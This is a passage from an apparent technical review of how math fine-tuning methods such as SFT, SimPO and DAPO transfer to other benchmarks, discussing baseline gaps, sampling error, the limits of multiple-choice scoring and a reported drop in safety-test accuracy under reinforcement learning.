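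Li takes this to mean that the gains were specific to the task. The models had learnt to handle GSM8K's short word problems and its answer format, and neither skill is much use for competition mathematics or resolving pronouns. Format alone can't explain the differences between methods, though, because SFT still beat SimPO by 12.5 points under flexible scoring in the original runs of the 1.5-billion-parameter model.

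The tests may also have been unable to detect a gain. Li reports no MATH score for the untrained model. All five methods would have transferred an improvement of about 7 points if that model had scored 20%, but none if it had scored 27%. The small spread between methods shows only that the choice of method made little difference, and even that conclusion is limited because the sampling error on MATH, about 0.6 points, is slightly larger than the spread.

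The general tests do have a baseline, and no method moved the 1.5-billion-parameter model's average by more than 0.29 points. But these tests are multiple-choice, and the model writes nothing; the scoring program compares the probabilities the model gives to the listed answers. The scores would barely show whether training had taught the model to reason more carefully, finish its answers or follow instructions more closely, and they would miss much of the harm training might have done.

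The flat general scores are therefore good evidence that training did not damage the model's stored knowledge, but weak evidence about how it performs on tasks that require written answers. Larger side effects appear when models write their answers. Lanchantin and colleagues saw them in mathematics after chat training, and Yuan saw them in a labelling task after training on long prose. Li did not test code or instruction following, where such effects might have appeared.

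Training on mathematics can also lower scores in other areas, even when the model samples fresh answers during training. *Exploration-Preserving Policy Optimization* (2026) trained Qwen2.5 7B with DAPO, a reinforcement learning method related to GRPO. The model's average score on science, general knowledge, safety and truthfulness tests declined during training, and it lost most of its initial accuracy on the safety test. Training with a modified objective, ExPPO, preserved that accuracy and raised both the average and the mathematics score above the starting model's.
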